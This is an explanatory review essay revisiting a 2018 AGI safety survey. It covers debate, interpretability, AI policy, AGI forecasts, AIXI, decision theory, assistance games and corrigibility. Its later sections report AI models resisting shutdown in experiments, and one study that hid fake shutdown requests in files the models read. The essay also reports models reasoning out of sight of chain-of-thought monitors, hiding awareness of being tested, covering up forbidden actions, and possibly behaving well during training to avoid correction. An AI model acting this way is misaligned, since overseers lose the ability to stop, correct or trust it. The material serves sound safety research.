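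Akbir Khan and colleagues ran one of the best tests with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but they saw the arguments and could tell which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate, and language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. This is much stronger evidence than the 2018 digit experiment. However, the debaters' advantage over the judges was access to a text, and a verified quotation can settle a dispute about a text. Quotations may not help judges if a superhuman system's advantage lies in its reasoning.

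Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had raised the main objection to debate in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, but neither side can identify the false step. The honest debater may therefore know that the conclusion is wrong but have no particular step to attack. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate that avoids the problem under certain mathematical assumptions, though it is an open question whether real arguments meet them.

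### Interpretability

Most of the survey's examples of intelligibility research tested a network from outside or visualized part of it. For example, the psychological tests in DeepMind's Psychlab led to a simple improvement in one RL agent. Other researchers used t-SNE, which arranges complex data on a flat map with similar items close together, to see which moments of an Atari game a network treated alike.

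Many researchers then tried to reverse-engineer networks completely. They soon found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons combines unrelated concepts in the same ones. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts first, usually by training a second network to re-express the original's activity in simpler parts.

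Two leading teams have since stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team's priorities had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

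One of Lindsey's reasons was that developers can now learn less from what models write. Many models reason in text before they answer, and people or software can check that text for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was a run of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

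In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an example of the new interpretability work. Their method starts with two copies of a language model. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a passage of English, and the second learns to recover the numbers from the passage alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for an accurate recovery, so the passage has to contain the information in the numbers. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

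This training does not require the English to be true. An inaccurate passage could earn a high reward if the second copy had learned to decode it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. By December, Anthropic was running monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use, though Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Others think it is too early to retreat from full explanation. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, believes researchers misread their early evidence. Much of it came from the image network InceptionV1, where they had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer. Cammarata reports that later improvements in network design make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues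 (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this for language models, finding that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Cammarata co-wrote that study, so it is not independent support, and he calls the larger claim a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, describing every neuron would not by itself explain why a model did what it did.

### Public policy

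In 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist. The European Union and its industry partners had by then committed more than €3 billion to AI and robotics research, but a first draft of a general policy framework had not yet appeared. In the United States, the Trump administration had dropped its predecessor's work on a federal framework and turned mostly to military AI and cyber-security.

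The statement is no longer true. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The risks to consider, according to the Act's preamble, include models that copy themselves and problems in keeping models under control. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. The law defines these to include a model escaping its developer's control and causing mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

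Both laws decide whom they cover by the computing power used in training, which officials can measure, rather than by the term AGI, and the EU placed its rules within a general law on AI. In that respect, Everitt, Lea and Hutter's other observation, that AGI policy was hard to separate from AI policy, still holds. But some proposals explicitly target superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

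The survey also mentioned "private" regulation, the rules that companies and professional bodies set for themselves. An example is Anthropic's safety roadmap, which has public goals and target dates. The company chooses the goals, decides when it has met them and can change them.

### Forecasts of AGI

The polls in the 2018 survey and a more recent one asked about different milestones:

| Who was asked | Milestone | Median year |
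|---|---|---|
| 21 attendees at a 2009 AGI conference | superhuman AGI | 2045 |
| 550 people in several groups | human-level AGI | 2040 to 2050 |
| 352 presenters at machine-learning conferences in 2015 | AI does every task better than human workers | 2061 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in mainly non-physical work | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | the same | 2047 |

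The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The forecasts concern an AI system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is the year when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

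This milestone leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than the one with a median of 2061. The 2026 dates also apply only if the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. By a rough calculation from the published figures, allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s. By these figures, expert opinion had moved surprisingly little in a decade of rapid progress.

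These forecasts may be too slow. The panel also predicted how long a software task the best AI would complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

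The earliest dates come from forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They relied on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would overturn their main conclusion. The panel's milestone also covers law, medicine, management and all other office work, so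 an AI that replaced every researcher at an AI company would still not meet it.

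## Approaches that faded, and what the survey left out

Research on human feedback and interpretability grew along with language models. Much of the other research in the 2018 survey was mathematics about idealised agents, and it has drawn less attention. One major programme closed, but researchers were still publishing on several of the other approaches in 2026.

### AIXI and causal models

Theorists proved some discouraging results about AIXI. Researchers had conjectured that it would eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that this is false, because AIXI may never become optimal if the starting weights for its hypotheses are badly chosen. More exploration can help, but in 2021 Michael Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent certain to become optimal must eventually try every possible sequence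 of actions, including those that would destroy it.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen designed a more cautious variant of AIXI. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, for some large L. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 100 and a familiar plan is worth 0.9. If the agent believes a new plan has a 98% chance of a reward of 1 forever and a 2% chance of −100 forever, that plan is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the agent keeps to the familiar one. If even its best plan is worth −1 or less, a trusted mentor, human or AI, takes over. Mentors also take control at random to show the agent new strategies, with a probability that falls to 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

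Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent comes to do about as well as its best mentor at nearly every step. They also proved that if a short program can recognise a kind of event, the agent, when acting on its own, never causes that kind of event before a mentor has. These guarantees are only as good as the mentors, and no real computer could run the full version.

Hutter still works on AIXI theory too, although developers train their systems by other methods. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Cole Wyeth extended AIXI to goals other than reward. They thought this might matter for alignment, since AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it was given. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, treats "universal AI" as the well-understood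 theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. Hutter and Shane Legg were among its co-authors.

Everitt moved on to causal models of agents. In 2021 he, Ryan Carey and three co-authors published a method for diagramming an agent's situation, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent may have an incentive to control anything on a path from its decision to its reward. For example, a system rewarded for clicks on the articles it recommends might gain by changing its readers' opinions, if opinions affect what they click on. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed objectives that leave out the reward gained along such a path. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) continued the work on diagrams by studying when an agent would benefit from observing something before it decides. Everitt also co-wrote *General agents contain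 world models* (2025), which proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

### Logical induction and functional decision theory

MIRI's agent foundations programme closed. One of its main results concerned uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot describe someone who is unsure of the 50th digit of π. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors dropped this assumption in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treated probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs bet on mathematical statements, and showed how to set the prices so that no efficient program can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. Everitt and colleagues called the model impressive.

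In functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Suppose two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Copies that follow causal decision theory consider only the effects of their own choice, so they defect. Copies that follow functional decision theory cooperate, because each chooses as if it were also deciding what the other does.

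Everitt and colleagues reported that functional decision theory appeared to avoid all known weaknesses of its main rivals. Critics soon proposed new weaknesses. In a 2019 example by the philosopher William MacAskill, a person must take either a free box with a bomb visible inside or a safe box that costs $100. The bomb is there because an almost infallible predictor expected the person to pay. Functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb, on the grounds that people who would do so almost never find one there.

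In June 2024 MIRI's agent foundations team left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had become pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. They based this on how soon they expected powerful AI to arrive, rather than on any fault in the mathematics.

### Assistance games

CIRL now usually goes by the broader name "assistance games". In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, who support the approach, called it "poorly studied" as a way to train AI assistants. They said this was because choosing actions while unsure of the goal takes an enormous amount of computation, and because the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments had mostly used small grids and about ten possible goals or fewer.

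Laidlaw and colleagues still preferred assistance games to RLHF, which can reward a system for fooling the people who judge it and gives it little reason to ask what they want. In an assistance game, the reward depends on a goal that only the person knows at first, so the system gains nothing by fooling the person and may benefit from asking questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helped to build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant gained a point for each correct change to a block and lost one for each wrong change. A standard RL algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. The researchers then trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and combined it with the search method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program.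 With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

The experiment did not include full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game, so it does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggested that one model could play a person with a hidden task while another judged whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant could then learn to exploit flaws in the judge.

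Theorists are also still working on the approach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses a limit on learning people's goals by watching them. Someone who puts the kettle on may want tea or coffee, and an observer can't tell which from that action, even if the person is perfectly rational. The paper proposes that people choose actions partly for what they reveal about their goals, and that the assistant interpret those actions with this in mind.

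### Side effects, safe exploration and containment

Work on impact measures continued after the survey. In 2019 Alex Turner and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. If it breaks a vase, it can no longer do anything that requires the vase, so it receives a penalty even if its reward function does not mention vases. Such penalties are harder to define for a language model, whose effects depend largely on what people do with its words.

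A quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimises. It ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, and picks at random from the best fraction of them. If that fraction is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so something a person would do one time in a million happens at most one time in 100,000. The penalty in RLHF for drifting from the original model has a similar purpose. Ebtekar and Cohen also describe 2025 work by Cohen and others on RL agents that stay close to a human demonstrator's behaviour.

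Their own agent is a recent example of research on safe exploration. Its mentors only need to know a safe action, whereas the people in Saunders and colleagues' earlier experiment had to recognise dangerous ones. Developers now routinely box AI agents by running them in restricted "sandboxes", although Everitt and colleagues doubted that a box would contain a highly intelligent system. Emulating a human brain is still far off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

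### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

The survey's three main approaches to corrigibility were to make an agent indifferent to shutdown, unaware of the possibility, or uncertain about its goals. The first two kinds of agent have no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to keep the off switch working.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled an agent that is unsure of its goals. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The person knows which, but the robot does not. Its options are worth:

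- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the person errs with probability p, they will sometimes block a good action or allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

which beats acting only when p is below 0.4. With gains and losses of equal size, this limit always equals the chance that the action is bad. A robot that was 99% sure of a good action would defer only to someone who erred less than 1% of the time. The more confident the robot is, the less reason it has to leave the switch alone.

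Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But their model assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. By their formula, someone who chose wrongly 27% of the time with 10 points at stake would do so 48% of the time with one point at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Everitt, Hutter and three co-authors considered such assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

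In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that the robot's own model might be wrong. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. It then prefers the risky action whatever people tell it, and ignores an order to shut down. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, this loses 2.5 points, which is more than the robot can gain from all the other cases together.

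If the designers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, people can again gain, by an average of 0.9 points. But this works only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the switch operates. Indifference does not reliably solve the problem, because the robot would avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that robots should sometimes disobey. For example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident. They proved that if people are not perfectly rational, a robot with an accurate model of them can serve them better by inferring what they want than by always obeying. But a robot that overlooks something people care about obeys too little, and they concluded that designers should err on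 the side of obedience for now. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on as little as possible, for example on one small, verified component. Carey's argument is stronger for an emergency switch, because people need it most when the rest of the system has failed.

A newer proposal is Elliott Thornley's POST-agency, in which an agent has preferences only between outcomes that last equally long, so it has no reason to prolong its own operation. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents on this principle to collect coins in a game that they could extend by pressing a button. Thorstad (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an ideal agent of this kind extends the game only half the time, even if a longer game would bring 100 coins instead of one. Cullen and colleagues were aware of this drawback.

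### Whether language models accept shutdown

A language model in use has no reward function for designers to adjust in these ways, so researchers have tested corrigibility by telling models to stop mid-task. In one experiment, Palisade Research warned models solving maths problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable of thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

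Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. In its version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs, and in 84% when the team warned it in the instructions to allow shutdown. Compliance reached 100% when the team told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, and stayed at 100% when the team added that a newer model would replace it.

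One reader replied that the model had still worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that the new instructions had only outweighed this reasoning. The reader added that developers could not write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers answered that trying to finish a particular task was not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. But the theory in the 2018 survey required only a goal that an agent cannot achieve once it is off, not a survival instinct. The maths experiment did find the behaviour this theory predicts, though clear instructions could suppress it.

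A larger experiment dealt with another ambiguity, which is that a model may not know whether a shutdown request is genuine. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests into recordings of software work and let seven models check each request's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, some of them with fake requests hidden in files or data that the models read. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

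| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

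Without the check, the models that stopped most reliably for a real request were also the easiest to stop with a fake one. Suspicion does not explain every refusal, because 61% of the failures in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, looked for a similar trade-off in a simpler test. They told twelve models either to act and accept a lower payoff, or to wait and give up a higher one. Seven mostly obeyed both instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped when told to and did not let users exploit them.

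Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but not that they would resist if the result would be catastrophic. The models in the maths experiment could do no serious harm, and most gave little sign of resistance. *ShutdownMod* covers many more tasks, but none with catastrophic stakes. It also leaves open whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown request, or resist in pursuit of a goal it had acquired in training.

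### What the survey left out

The survey left out the possibility that training might give a system a goal other than the one in its reward function. Everitt, Lea and Hutter asked whether an agent would keep the goals its designers gave it, which assumes that it has those goals. Training selects a network that earns high reward in the situations it meets, and networks with different goals might do so. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, set out this problem and used the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. In the worst case, such a system might behave well during training so that nobody would correct its goal.

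Lauro Langosco and colleagues later gave a simple example of a wrongly learned goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, even though the reward function had correctly rewarded it for getting the coin.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for shutdown. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár showed that an agent may be very likely to avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation if every reward function that fits its training is equally likely. Thorstad rejects that assumption because trained models generalise, so one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But the CoinRun agent also generalised, and it had learned the wrong goal.

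Everitt, Lea and Hutter could have included this problem in May 2018. Yudkowsky had already described "optimization daemons" on Arbital, a website the survey cites on another subject, though the detailed argument and the experiments came later. The survey's paragraph on malign belief distributions covers a related danger, in which agents inside a system's hypotheses influence its decisions.

The survey also leaves out large language models, though it cites Jilk's claim that an AGI would need a faculty for concepts and language, and that the development of such systems could show that AGI was near. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and by early 2018 others had shown that training first on ordinary text helped networks with many language tasks. But OpenAI released its first GPT model on 11 June 2018, less than three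 weeks after the extended version of the survey, and nobody could yet have seen what much larger models would do. The survey's emphasis on RL was partly right, since developers now use RL to train language models that have already learned from text.

The survey did not discuss tests for dangerous abilities either. It covered continual ethics tests and DeepMind's grid worlds, which test how a system behaves rather than what it can do. Capability tests became urgent when general-purpose models began to acquire skills their developers had not planned. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Everitt and colleagues had listed both among the things an AGI might do, but in 2018 there was no general-purpose system to test.
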